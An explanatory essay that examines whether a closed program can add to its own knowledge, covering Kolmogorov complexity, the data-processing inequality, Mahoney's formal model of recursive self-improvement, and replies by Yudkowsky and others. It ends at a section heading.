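# Can a program increase its own knowledge, and what would building general intelligence cost?

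## The two questions and the ideas behind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Two long-running questions about it are whether a program can add to its own knowledge without outside input, and what building AGI would cost. The answers are linked. If a program can work out whatever it needs on its own, its builders pay for a starting program, computers and electricity. If it cannot, there is also the cost of collecting the missing knowledge from the world, much of it from people's heads.

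Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who writes data-compression software, addressed both questions between 2008 and 2013. He first argued that a program cannot gain knowledge by rewriting itself in isolation. He then estimated, as he recalls in *The Future of AI* (2025), that automating all human labour would cost $1 quadrillion, most of it for collecting what people know. On the first question, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, argues in *Complexity and Intelligence* that a sealed program can become more capable without its mathematical complexity changing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that computation creates information for anyone whose computing time is limited. On the second, researchers who start from the computing capacity of the human brain estimate much lower costs, while some cognitive scientists think no feasible amount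 of computing would be enough.

The first question is about what is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which a program produces a better version of itself, which produces a better one again. METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, complains in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that some writers apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models, while others reserve it for strong feedback. Mahoney's sense was much narrower. In a message of September 2008, which Denis (2008) quotes in *Re: A model of RSI*, he required that the process use no external information beyond what it had at the start. That rule excluded machine learning, human education and evolution, though he was willing to consider books on how to write books. His subject was therefore the closed program, which receives no outside information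 after it starts, unlike a language model training on text from the internet.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Anyone who claims that a program cannot gain knowledge needs a way to measure knowledge. Mahoney used Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string, however long that program takes to run. Programs are strings, so they have a Kolmogorov complexity too.

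The first million decimal digits of π fill about 3.3 million bits when written out, and counting how often each digit occurs gives no way to shorten them. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, imagines a sender, Alice, who wants to transmit ten billion digits of π. A separate code for each digit uses 4 bits per digit. Grouping the digits in threes, with 10 bits for each of the thousand possible groups, only reduces this to 3.33. But Alice can instead send a formula, 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …), and the number of digits she wants, and the receiver's computer can calculate them. For a million digits, that number takes 20 bits, and the formula adds a short, fixed amount.

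If you flip a fair coin a million times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly no program much shorter than the resulting list will reproduce it. This is because there are 2^1,000,000 possible lists and far fewer short programs. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, show that fewer than one list in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than the list itself. So the chance that a particular list of a million flips has a program more than 20 bits shorter is below one in a million.

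This makes pure noise about as complex as a string of its length can be, which is awkward for a measure of knowledge. The measure also doesn't count running time. Alice's formula converges so slowly that each further correct digit takes about ten times as many terms, and a million digits would take roughly 10^1,000,000 terms, more than any computer will ever get through. Much faster formulas for π also have short programs, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure the difference in speed.

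The choice of programming language matters little because it changes the result by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A more serious limitation is that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Ordinary compression software gives an upper estimate, and Grünwald and Vitányi describe how researchers use it as a practical substitute.

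From the definition follows an inequality on which much of the first question turns. Write K for Kolmogorov complexity, x for an input and f for a computable function, meaning a fixed procedure that a computer can carry out. Then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on x. To see why, take the shortest program for x, add the shortest program for f, and add a few instructions that feed the one into the other. The result is a program for f(x), so the shortest program for f(x) cannot be longer. A closed program has only the input that its author built in. Whatever it finally prints has at most the complexity of the program plus that input, give or take the constant.

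Without the constant, the statement is false. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, listed among the arguments against self-improvement the claim that a Turing machine (an idealised computer) cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Peter de Blanc answered with a counterexample, which McCabe (2008) quotes in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*. A machine outputs a copy of itself with a model number one higher, the copy does the same, and so on without end. All these machines differ, and only finitely many machines have a complexity no greater than the original's, so a descendant eventually exceeds it. The excess is small, though, because specifying the billionth descendant takes only the original machine and the number one billion, which fits in 30 bits.

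A program that flips physical coins and stores the results adds about one bit of complexity per flip, with no obvious gain to anyone. The inequality, as applied to a closed program, therefore assumes that the program has no source of true randomness.

### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

A million stored coin flips are of no use for predicting tomorrow's weather. To measure how much a program's contents reveal about something else, information theorists use mutual information: how many bits one thing tells you about another. The definition starts from entropy, H(X), which is the average number of bits that a sender needs to communicate the outcome of X with the best possible code. The mutual information between X and Y is the part of that uncertainty which disappears once you learn Y:

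I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Ann draws a number from 1 to 8, with equal chances. Stating it takes 3 bits. Ben gets a note that gives only the pair containing the number: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 or 7–8. Two candidates remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the note carries 3 − 1 = 2 bits about Ann's number. Ben then passes the note to a program that has no other contact with Ann. If the program keeps only "upper half" or "lower half", 1 bit remains. If it translates the note into French or makes a thousand copies, there are still 2 bits. If it flips a coin and prints one exact number from the pair, the printout looks more precise than the note. But anyone who reads it and knows how the program works still faces two equally likely candidates, so it also carries 2 bits, and no other processing of the note can raise that to 3.

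The general result is the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot raise its mutual information with the source it came from. Let W be the source, D the data, and P anything that a program computes from D without further access to W. Then I(W;P) ≤ I(W;D). Bédard proves it by writing the information that D and P together carry about W in two ways:

I(W;D) + I(W;P|D) = I(W;P) + I(W;D|P)

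Here I(W;P|D) is the information P adds about W for someone who already has D. It is zero because P came from D alone. The last term, the information D adds about W for someone who already has P, cannot be negative. So I(W;D) is at least as large as I(W;P).

The theorem depends on the condition "from D alone". If the program can ask Ann whether her number is even, it obtains the third bit at once. The theorem still holds, but the data now include her answer.

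Entropy is an average over possible draws, so a result about entropy alone doesn't rule out a gain in a single lucky case. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* recounts Leonid Levin's proof that no deterministic algorithm can raise the information in one individual string about another by more than a constant. An algorithm that makes random choices can get lucky, but according to a result in *Algorithmic Statistics*, the probability of gaining d bits falls roughly as 2^−d. The chance of gaining 30 bits would be about one in a billion.

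The theorem leaves out any fact that could not have been otherwise. Most people don't know the millionth digit of π, for example, but the digit is not random, so its entropy is zero, and by this measure nobody lacks any information about it.

### Three meanings of "knowledge"

Part of the disagreement about closed programs comes from the word "knowledge", which people use for at least three different quantities.

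One measure of knowledge is the amount of information stored, given by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A terabyte of digits of π contains very little information because a short program can generate it, while a terabyte of recorded coin flips contains about a terabyte.

Another is the number of bits about the world, which is mutual information with some state of affairs that might have been different, such as Ann's number or how a particular hospital ward arranges its night shifts. Someone who has no data bearing on these bits cannot get them by reasoning alone. It is hard to establish how many of them a person carries, but Mahoney estimated that a human brain can learn 10^9 bits, a hundred times the 10^7 bits of genetic information. He counted this in favour of self-improvement because it leaves people able to understand their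 own code.

"Knowledge" can also mean the answers available in a given time. If someone multiplies two secret 300-digit prime numbers and publishes the product, a reader with unlimited time could work out both primes, because the product determines them completely. In practice, no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer recover them within a human lifetime. Adding the two primes to the published product would add almost nothing to its Kolmogorov complexity, yet they would be valuable to a codebreaker. The example illustrates usable information, which is the information that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. Finzi and colleagues build their theory on this idea.

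One example shows how the three differ. Someone loads a computer with the rules of chess and a learning procedure, seals it off, and lets it play against itself for a year, with every "random" choice coming from a fixed formula. At the end, its Kolmogorov complexity exceeds that of the starting program by little more than the bits needed to state how long it ran. It has no information about who won last month's tournament. But given a hard position and one minute to reply, it may play far better than it did on the first day. Finzi and colleagues' real example is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned from the rules without any human games and reached superhuman strength. Two people can agree on everything that happened inside the sealed computer and still disagree about whether it gained knowledge, because one counts stored bits and finds only a few new ones, while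 the other wants a good move within the minute and gets a better one than before.

### Three meanings of "cost"

Estimates of what AGI would cost vary enormously, partly because they cover different things. Training cost is the cost of producing a model once. Running cost is the cost of using the trained model, per task or per hour of work. The cost of automating all human labour is larger than either, because it includes running enough systems to do everyone's job and whatever those systems must first learn about each job. Mahoney's quadrillion dollars is an estimate of this last kind, so it isn't directly comparable to the training cost of one model.

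The computing part of any of these costs is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so it measures speed rather than the total amount of work. The two are easy to confuse, especially as many authors write "FLOPs" for the plural of FLOP. A chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

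Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. Running the trained model takes about 2 × N FLOP per token. Finzi and colleagues use both approximations. The 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes about three times as much computation per token because the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter.

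In an invented but realistic example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. One chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 190 years, and ten thousand such chips would need about a week if they shared the work perfectly. At $2 an hour per chip, the computing would cost about $3.3 million. Generating a thousand-token reply takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, or a fifth of a second on one chip.

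So the running cost is negligible for one user but can be large across many. Under these two rules, using the model takes more computing than training it did once the model has processed 30 trillion tokens, three times as many as it trained on. A system that did the work of whole professions would pass that point quickly, and its running cost would then matter more than its training cost.

These calculations leave out the price of training data, which depends on whether a program can increase its own knowledge. The owner can buy more FLOP if the system lacks only answers it could compute from what it already has, but if it lacks information about the world, the owner has to pay for observation or for the time of people who already have that information. Mahoney assumed that people would pass on what they know no faster than they can speak or type.

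## The argument that a closed program cannot add to its own knowledge

In June 2008 Mahoney asked the readers of SL4, a mailing list about the future of AI, whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement. He wanted a simulated world, however simple, in which programs make themselves more intelligent without help. If nobody could build even that, he saw no reason to believe that people were about to start such a process for real. Mahoney listed four arguments against the idea:

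- No Turing machine can output a machine more complex than itself.
- An agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.
- Nobody knows how to test for IQs above 200.
- Nobody, as far as he knew, had a model of self-improvement that did without evolution.

Mahoney's conditions were strict. He excluded genetic algorithms because they change programs at random and select the survivors using an outside test that the programs did not choose. Five days later he added that a parent program must have sole authority to judge its children. In the September message that Denis quotes, he required the agents to know from the start what the goal is, how to compute it and how to test whether they are getting closer. Education does not meet this condition because teacher and student have different goals. Evolution does not meet it either, because it favours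 competitive fitness while animals want to eat, have sex and stay alive.

### Mahoney's formal model

By September Mahoney had written his own self-improving program, which he called "rather trivial", and drafted a paper to go with it. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sets out Mahoney's definitions from that paper.

A goal is a function G that gives every natural number a score. P(t) is the number that program P prints when given the input t and t steps to run, or 0 if it has not finished by then. P has the goal G if, from some point on, increasing t never lowers the score G(P(t)) and a large enough increase always raises it.

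A program Q improves on P if both have the goal G, Q scores higher than P at some time t, and P does not score higher than Q at any later time. This definition corrects two apparent errors in Yampolskiy's text. He writes that P and Q have "goal Q", although Q is a program. His last condition also requires that Q never score higher than P, which contradicts the condition before it. Mahoney presumably meant the last condition to stop P from overtaking Q again. *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, also by Yampolskiy, contains the same formulas.

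An improving sequence is an endless series of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, … in which each improves on the one before. So that programs can produce other programs, Mahoney allows −1 as a special input. P₁ is then a recursively self-improving program if the series is an improving sequence and

Pₙ(−1) = Pₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ 1

Reddy (2020), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, cites Mahoney's draft and uses the same definition. His examples are a program that improves at chess by playing against itself and one that searches for large primes within t steps by varying its own source code and testing the variants.

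A much duller program also qualifies. Suppose each number's score is the number itself, so the goal is to print large numbers. When Pₙ receives a time t, it prints n × t. When it receives −1, it prints a copy of itself with n increased by one. Once t is large enough for the multiplication to finish, P₁ prints t, P₂ prints 2t, P₃ prints 3t, and every later version also scores higher than the one before it.

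But P₁ also prints 2t if it gets twice the time. In the message of 16 September, Mahoney conceded that, under his paper's definitions, a program that rewrites itself is no different from an ordinary program that has a goal and would produce better output if it ran longer. He asked the list how else to define self-improvement meaningfully. He had complained that no model existed, and he supplied one, but only by including programs that nobody would call intelligent.

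### Why complexity grows only logarithmically

The draft's more important result is a limit on how complex the nth version, Pₙ, can be. This limit follows from what a complete description of Pₙ has to contain.

One part is the first version, P₁. Another is the number n. The rest is a short instruction: run the current program on −1, replace it with whatever it prints, and stop at version n. Nothing else is necessary, because a closed program without randomness has no other source of variation. Therefore

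K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c

where c is the length of the instruction, the same for every n and every starting program.

Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits. The code must also mark where the number ends, and a coding in Legg (2018), *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, does both in at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits. For a trillion generations this comes to 39.9 + 10.6 + 1, or about 52 bits. A program that produced one new version every second would need almost 32,000 years to get that far, and would have added less than seven bytes to its complexity, apart from the fixed instruction.

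Mahoney thought a human brain can learn 10^9 bits. A closed program would need roughly 2^(10^9) generations to gain that much complexity on its own, and no computer could run even a tiny fraction of them.

Peter de Blanc's machine outputs a copy of itself with a higher model number, and each copy does the same. Somewhere in this sequence, a machine must output one more complex than itself, which refutes Mahoney's first argument as he worded it. But each machine can exceed the complexity of the previous one by at most a constant, because it can be described as "run the previous machine and take its output."

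These small excesses don't add up, because the description can include an instruction to repeat the step a trillion times instead of listing every step. If they did add up, a trillion steps contributing 100 bits each would give the last machine 12.5 terabytes of new information. De Blanc's machine grows about as fast as the limit allows, since anyone can read n off the trillionth copy, but its extra bits record only how many generations have passed.

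The bound is a theorem that holds for any closed deterministic process, whether or not the versions get better. Yampolskiy takes it to mean that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice, but that follows only if knowledge means Kolmogorov complexity.

### Why random bits do not help

A program that stores coin flips escapes the bound. Whether any of those bits could be information about something else is a separate matter, which Levin settled in the 1970s and 1980s. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper first published in 1984, defines the mutual information of two individual strings as

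I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. If x and y are the same list of a million coin flips, one description serves for both, and they share about a million bits. If they are two separate lists, describing both almost certainly takes about two million bits, and they share next to nothing.

Levin compares trying to increase this quantity by computation or chance to torturing a witness who knows nothing about the crime. A deterministic algorithm can add no more than a constant. An algorithm that also draws a random string z can exceed this with a lucky draw, so *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (Vereshchagin, 2019) bounds an average instead. If the gain is the amount by which I((x,z):y) exceeds I(x:y), then the average of 2^gain over all draws is at most a constant. Large gains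 are therefore exponentially unlikely, because a gain of k bits has weight 2^k in that average.

Suppose y is a secret 20-bit password, and a program guesses it by flipping twenty coins. The guess is right with a probability of about one in a million, and in that case the program gains 20 bits of information about y. Using the coins more cleverly can improve these odds by at most a constant factor. The program also cannot tell whether its guess is right without trying the password, and then it is no longer closed.

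A program that tries simple strings first can more easily find a password with a pattern, such as twenty zeros. *Forbidden Information* describes this as an "Occam Razor" effect, in which obtaining a string without any initial information about it is as hard as obtaining its shortest description.

The same inequalities rule out a more promising plan, in which the program makes many random variants of itself and keeps the good ones. Levin's result covers any combination of random and deterministic steps, so the plan cannot add information about the world if the program's own code selects the variants. Natural selection can add such information because which organisms survive depends on the environment. This difference is a firmer reason for Mahoney's ban on outside tests than his remarks about conflicting goals.

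Levin also proposes an Independence Postulate, the assumption that physical processes contain almost no information about sequences that only a non-computable mathematical property can specify. If the postulate is right, the library of all mathematical publications, one of his examples, contains almost no information about the set of all true arithmetical statements of fewer than 10 billion symbols. A program would not obtain that set by interacting with the world, and human mathematicians don't have it either, so a closed program would be at no disadvantage to people on this kind of mathematical knowledge.

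A closed program's disadvantage concerns facts that could have been otherwise, and here the theorems support Mahoney's argument. Let y be a record of how every hospital ward in a country arranges its night shifts. A closed program's information about y stays within a constant of what its author gave it, except with exponentially small probability. But no theorem determines how many bits of such information a general intelligence needs, or how many an author could supply at the start. Mahoney's figures for people suggest that the first number is large. If 10^7 bits of genes and 10^9 bits of learning both measure complexity, an adult inherited at most a hundredth of the 10^9 bits, and the rest, apart from noise, came from outside.

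### From complexity to intelligence

The argument that a closed program cannot become more intelligent requires a link between complexity and ability. The closest thing to a proven link is a theorem that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, published in a 2006 technical report.

Legg considers programs that read the beginning of a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes. He proves that, even with unlimited time, memory and data, any predictor that can learn every computable sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

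For any predictor p, the proof constructs a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what p predicts from the preceding digits, so p gets every digit wrong. The sequence is hardly more complex than p, because a program that generates it needs only p and an instruction to reverse each prediction. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as complex as itself, and one that succeeds on every sequence up to complexity n must be at least that complex.

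Together with the logarithmic bound, this limits closed self-improvement. If the first version has a complexity of a million bits, even its trillionth descendant cannot learn all sequences whose complexity exceeds a million bits by more than about 52 bits plus a constant. Mahoney cites Legg's paper in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, where he asks how small a self-improving program could be. His tentative answer is the complexity of the hardware or programming language, plus "some model of the environment of unknown complexity".

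But the theorem is about learning every sequence up to some complexity, and the world doesn't present a program with every sequence. Legg also shows that very simple predictors can learn some sequences of any complexity. For example, a program that always predicts zero will learn a sequence of a billion random digits followed by endless zeros. Slightly better programs can learn any repeating pattern, however long and complicated. Two programs of the same complexity can therefore differ greatly in how well they predict the sequences they actually encounter, and the theorem doesn't prevent one from producing the other.

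Legg points out that his result still holds for measures of complexity that take running time into account. The logarithmic bound does not, because following the short description of the trillionth version means running through all the earlier versions, and a description that produces the program quickly may have to be much longer. Combining the two theorems therefore means leaving running time out of both.

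In 2023 a Twitter user called Anton (@atroyn) tried to link intelligence directly to complexity. *Contra Anton 🏴‍☠️ on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes most of his argument. He defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from available information, and every predicting program has a Kolmogorov complexity. He argues that a more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex itself. Self-improvement would then require a program to output a more complex one, which he considers impossible.

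That last step needs de Blanc's correction that small increases are possible, but this barely weakens the argument. The weak point is the claim that a better predictor must be more complex. Anton defends it by saying that if a simpler program predicted the world equally well, the original would not have been the minimal expression of that level of intelligence. But the Kolmogorov complexity of a program is the length of the shortest program with exactly the same behaviour, including its mistakes. A program that behaves differently may be both shorter and more accurate.

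A commenter on the post imagines two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured points and draws straight lines between them. The second uses a parabola calculated from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. It is simpler and predicts better. Another program might contain several megabytes of false data, which would make it more complex and its predictions worse.

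Other commenters noted that Anton would have a point if the starting program were the shortest one that reaches its level of accuracy. No better predictor could then be shorter, and a closed program can only produce successors that are slightly more complex than itself. A program written by people is very unlikely to be the shortest. It probably contains a great deal of complexity that contributes nothing to its predictions, and a successor could drop this and still predict better. Nobody knows how much a program could improve this way, and there is no general procedure for finding out because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

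McCabe had made a related objection on SL4 in 2008. He wrote that a billion PCs probably have a complexity within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's, but nobody would expect them to be only slightly more useful. If the PCs are identical, the difference in complexity is even smaller than he allowed, because "make a billion of these" adds only about 30 bits. Yudkowsky, replying in *Complexity and Intelligence*, also disputes the step from complexity to intelligence. That step is an assumption with less support than any other step in the argument, and it is false as a general rule.

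### Judging a more intelligent successor

Mahoney's second argument, which doesn't depend on complexity, is that even if a program could write a more intelligent successor, it would have to recognise that successor among all the worse ones. He thought that doing so would require the successor's level of intelligence.

Mahoney considered the objection that a program could test itself on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes or proving a theorem that a machine can verify. For example, a program could play chess against a randomly modified copy of itself, with the loser to be deleted. Mahoney expected this to produce very good chess players after many rounds, but a modified copy might refuse to accept the rules and kill its opponent after losing its queen. Chess is also finite, so the players would eventually solve it and be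 unable to improve further.

Factoring larger and larger numbers avoids the second flaw. Mahoney objected that nobody has proved factoring to be hard, and people believe it is only because so many have tried and failed. Even a class of problems proved hard in general would contain many easy cases. He concluded that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

His reasons don't fully support that conclusion. Multiplying two large random primes takes no skill at factoring, yet it creates a problem that, as far as anyone knows, no ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. If factoring is hard, the test works even if nobody has proved that it is. The only part of the objection that remains is that a good factoring program may be good at nothing else.

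Mahoney also described a more general contest, in which a program makes up problems whose solutions are easy to check but may or may not be hard to find, then competes with a modified copy of itself to solve them. He believed it would fail because the copy would on average be less intelligent than its parent, and the test would be too weak to make up for this. He offered no proof, but thought the model might be simple enough to try in software.

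Yampolskiy raises further problems with testing. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, and being very intelligent is such a property. A self-improving program could get around this by considering only successors of a kind it can analyse, and Yampolskiy accepts that the theorem does not apply to programs designed for a specific goal. He then asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. He also conjectures that even the simplest program capable of improving itself may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. He calls this the "Munchausen obstacle", after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

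However, he offers a formal proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Let R be a program that cannot solve some problem X. Suppose R modifies its own code and can then solve X. The modification could count as part of R's process of solving X, so R was able to solve X all along, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore, no modification that R makes can enable it to solve X.

The proof works only if "can solve" means "would solve eventually, given unlimited time and after any amount of rewriting". By that definition, a program could never improve itself, because the original already counts as able to solve anything its descendants can solve. With a time limit, the contradiction disappears. Suppose a program cannot answer a certain question within a second, but can build a table of answers in a week. Once it has built the table, it can look up the answer within a second. Mahoney's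 model has a time limit in its definition, and in that model even a program that prints multiples of t improves on itself without contradiction.

### The "bootstrap fallacy"

Many AI researchers came to doubt self-improvement because of repeated failures, not because of Kolmogorov complexity. Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that a fairly large part of the field used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit. Self-improvement was a topic in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began under that name, and fifty years of attempts had produced systems that improved for a while and then stopped.

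The most cited examples were AM and Eurisko, two programs by Douglas Lenat. AM searched for interesting mathematical concepts, and Eurisko could also revise the rules that guided its search. They came closer than anything else to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but after promising starts both made little further progress. Yampolskiy describes a similar pattern in programs that optimise other programs for speed. If such a program optimises its own source code, it may become perhaps 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second, and after a few more rounds it stops improving.

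Hall also gives a theoretical argument for the fallacy. Every learning system needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrows what the system can learn, so any system that learns fast enough to be useful will have limited generality. This resembles Legg's theorem, but it is much less precise and doesn't establish where the limit lies. Chimpanzees have a low limit, since no chimpanzee will ever build an artificial chimpanzee, and Hall considers the possibility that the human limit is only somewhat higher.

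He rejects the fallacy. The failures up to 2007 were of particular systems, which he thinks may all have been below some threshold of generality that a better system could cross. He finds the argument from science most convincing. Individual scientists have limited memories and die, but the scientific community keeps learning, with no visible upper limit, and has replaced many of the intuitions that people are born with. A machine with human-level intelligence could imitate a whole community of scientists and so keep learning in the same open-ended way.

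This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all learning systems must eventually stall. It doesn't refute Mahoney, because scientists look through telescopes and run experiments, and his definition excludes both. If someone sealed Hall's artificial community inside a computer, its members could still do mathematics, analyse the data they had brought with them and design better versions of themselves, but they could not learn anything about the world that they couldn't infer from their initial data.

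## The argument that computation produces knowledge a program did not have

Yudkowsky imagined a sealed community much larger than Hall's and concluded that it could become better at mathematics than any human. In *Complexity and Intelligence* he accepts that a closed system without true randomness cannot increase its Kolmogorov complexity, but he denies that a program needs more complexity to become more capable. The logarithmic growth in de Blanc's example is too small to affect this argument.

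Complexity in the mathematical sense has little to do with how intricate something is. Suppose the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, a figure Yudkowsky uses for illustration. A program of that length could produce the entire universe, including every planet and species. A program that printed only the Earth would have to be much longer, because it would also have to pick out the Earth. In another of his examples, a program simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner. However intricate that organism is, its complexity is no greater than the program's. A few million random changes to its genes would make it far more complex and would probably kill it.

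### The halting problem

The best mathematical reason for linking complexity to ability comes from the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will ever stop. As in Legg's proof, a program slightly longer than any proposed solver can defeat it by doing the opposite of what the solver predicts. A solver that is right about every program of up to N bits must therefore have a complexity of about N bits.

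Yudkowsky argues that although a solver for all N-bit programs must be complex, it does not follow that a program has to take in complexity from outside before it can solve harder problems. A program can be complex without being able to solve anything, and adding random bits would make it more complex without helping it at all.

The right extra bits would help a program solve the halting problem, though. Among all programs of at most N bits that eventually stop, one runs longest. A solver that contains this program can run it, count the steps and then run every other program of at most N bits for the same number of steps. Any program still running will never stop. This solver needs only about N bits. Yudkowsky had written that he would "drop dead of shock" if a machine with 500 internal states could solve the halting problem for all 50-state machines, and he conceded when readers told him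 that one exists. But no general method can identify the longest-running program, so nobody can build such solvers on purpose.

Yudkowsky argues that observing the world would not supply those bits either. With unlimited memory and time, a closed program can write out every possible sensory experience up to a given length, together with its own reaction to each. This list includes any proof that the program would accept on seeing it written in the sky. Observation therefore cannot teach it any mathematics that it could not, in principle, work out alone. A program with limited computing power, however, can learn mathematics from outside. If it could never factor a certain large number, it gains a great deal when someone tells it the factors, which it can check with one multiplication.

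### A civilisation inside a 400-bit program

Yudkowsky then describes a 400-bit program that simulates an enormous universe. Life evolves on one of its planets, becomes intelligent, develops science and builds computers. Over trillions of years or far longer, a civilisation spreads across the galaxies. Finally the program sends the inhabitants a problem and a threat to destroy their universe if they answer wrongly.

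By Kolmogorov's measure, the civilisation and everything it has learned amount to 400 bits, because the program generates all of it. The programmer is far more complex, since singling out one particular human brain takes many more than 400 bits. Yudkowsky still expects the civilisation to be much more powerful than the programmer. The civilisation's mathematical ability began with natural selection, which keeps whatever works. Selection produced minds that could generalise from experience, and those minds then improved their own methods, all without input from outside the program.

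Nobody has shown that 400 bits would be enough. The starting state of a universe may need many more, and chance events would add further bits unless the simulated physics is deterministic. But a program of a million bits would equally support the argument that ability can grow while complexity stays almost constant or even falls. McCabe's billion PCs are a smaller example, as is the parabola that predicts a thrown ball better than a hundred stored measurements.

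The assumption of unlimited computing power matters more. Yudkowsky admits that a closed program running on a laptop might be more limited in practice. The only theoretical limit he gives is that such a program could not surpass an unimaginably large civilisation at mathematics. For example, it could not work out the longest time that a 100-state machine can run before stopping. That limit is far above human ability, but we can't infer from it how far a real computer could get in a year.

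### Counting the running time

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also replied to Anton, compares AlphaZero after one game against itself with AlphaZero after 10^20 games, an example much like the sealed chess computer. The code for the two versions differs only in the few characters that specify the number of games, but anyone who wants a strong Go opponent right now will prefer the second. Kolmogorov complexity does not reflect this difference because it sets no limit on running time, and someone with unlimited time could start from the first version and wait.

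The earlier example of two secret 300-digit primes shows that something with a short description can take a great deal of work to compute. A few lines of code can recover the primes from their product N by dividing N by 2, 3, 4 and so on until a division leaves no remainder. Given N, the complexity of its factors is therefore at most the length of those few lines. But the search could take about 10^300 divisions. At 10^18 divisions a second, that is 10^282 seconds, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. The known faster methods are still impractical. A randomly chosen 300-digit prime has an entropy of about 987 bits, but someone who already has N gains no information in Shannon's sense by factoring it.

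Kolmogorov intended to study how the length of the shortest program depends on the effort allowed, but according to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) he never published the work. The usual measure is K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that produces x in at most t steps. It never rises as t increases. As far as anyone knows, its value for the smaller prime factor of N stays at hundreds of bits while t is too small for factoring. Once t is large enough, it drops to the length of the factoring program.

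Leonid Levin combined length and time in a single number. As *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it,

Kt(x) = the smallest possible value of (program length + log₂ running time)

over all programs that produce x. Doubling the running time counts as much as adding one bit to the program. Writing out a 300-digit prime takes about 997 bits, and a search through 10^300 candidates also adds about 997, so searching blindly costs as much as storing the answer. A better method would cost less. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure is computable, as *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) points out. A program that simply prints x gives an upper limit, and only finitely many combinations of length and time lie below it.

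Levin's measure gives surprisingly little support to the claim that computation produces knowledge. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) considers using it in place of Kolmogorov's and gives the resulting bound, in which running time contributes only its logarithm. For a closed program that carries out 10^18 steps a second, that contribution is about 85 bits after a year and 88 after ten. Under Kolmogorov's measure, a trillion generations of self-improvement add at most 52 bits, so the two limits are of similar size.

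Charles Bennett's logical depth measures the number of steps needed to compute a string from a nearly shortest program. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) defines it as the shortest running time of any program that produces the string and can be compressed by at most b bits. This limit rules out a program that simply stores the result of a long calculation. A list of coin flips is shallow because its shortest program just prints the list. A table of perfect moves for every chess position would probably be deep, since the rules are short but computing the table from them would take an enormous number of steps.

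Under Bennett's "slow growth law", summarised in *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that uses randomness can do so only with low probability. A closed program can therefore create depth, but only by running for a long time. However, the measure is unstable. Antunes and his co-authors construct strings for which increasing b by one bit changes the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function.

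Depth also gives an odd result for the factoring example. N together with its factors is shallow, because a short program can start from the two primes and multiply them. K^t and Kt have a related limitation, because they depend on the best description that exists, even if nobody has it. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret number into a long string that looks like noise. The string has a short and fast program, so K^t and Kt are small, but someone without the secret number still cannot predict the next digit.

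### Usable information

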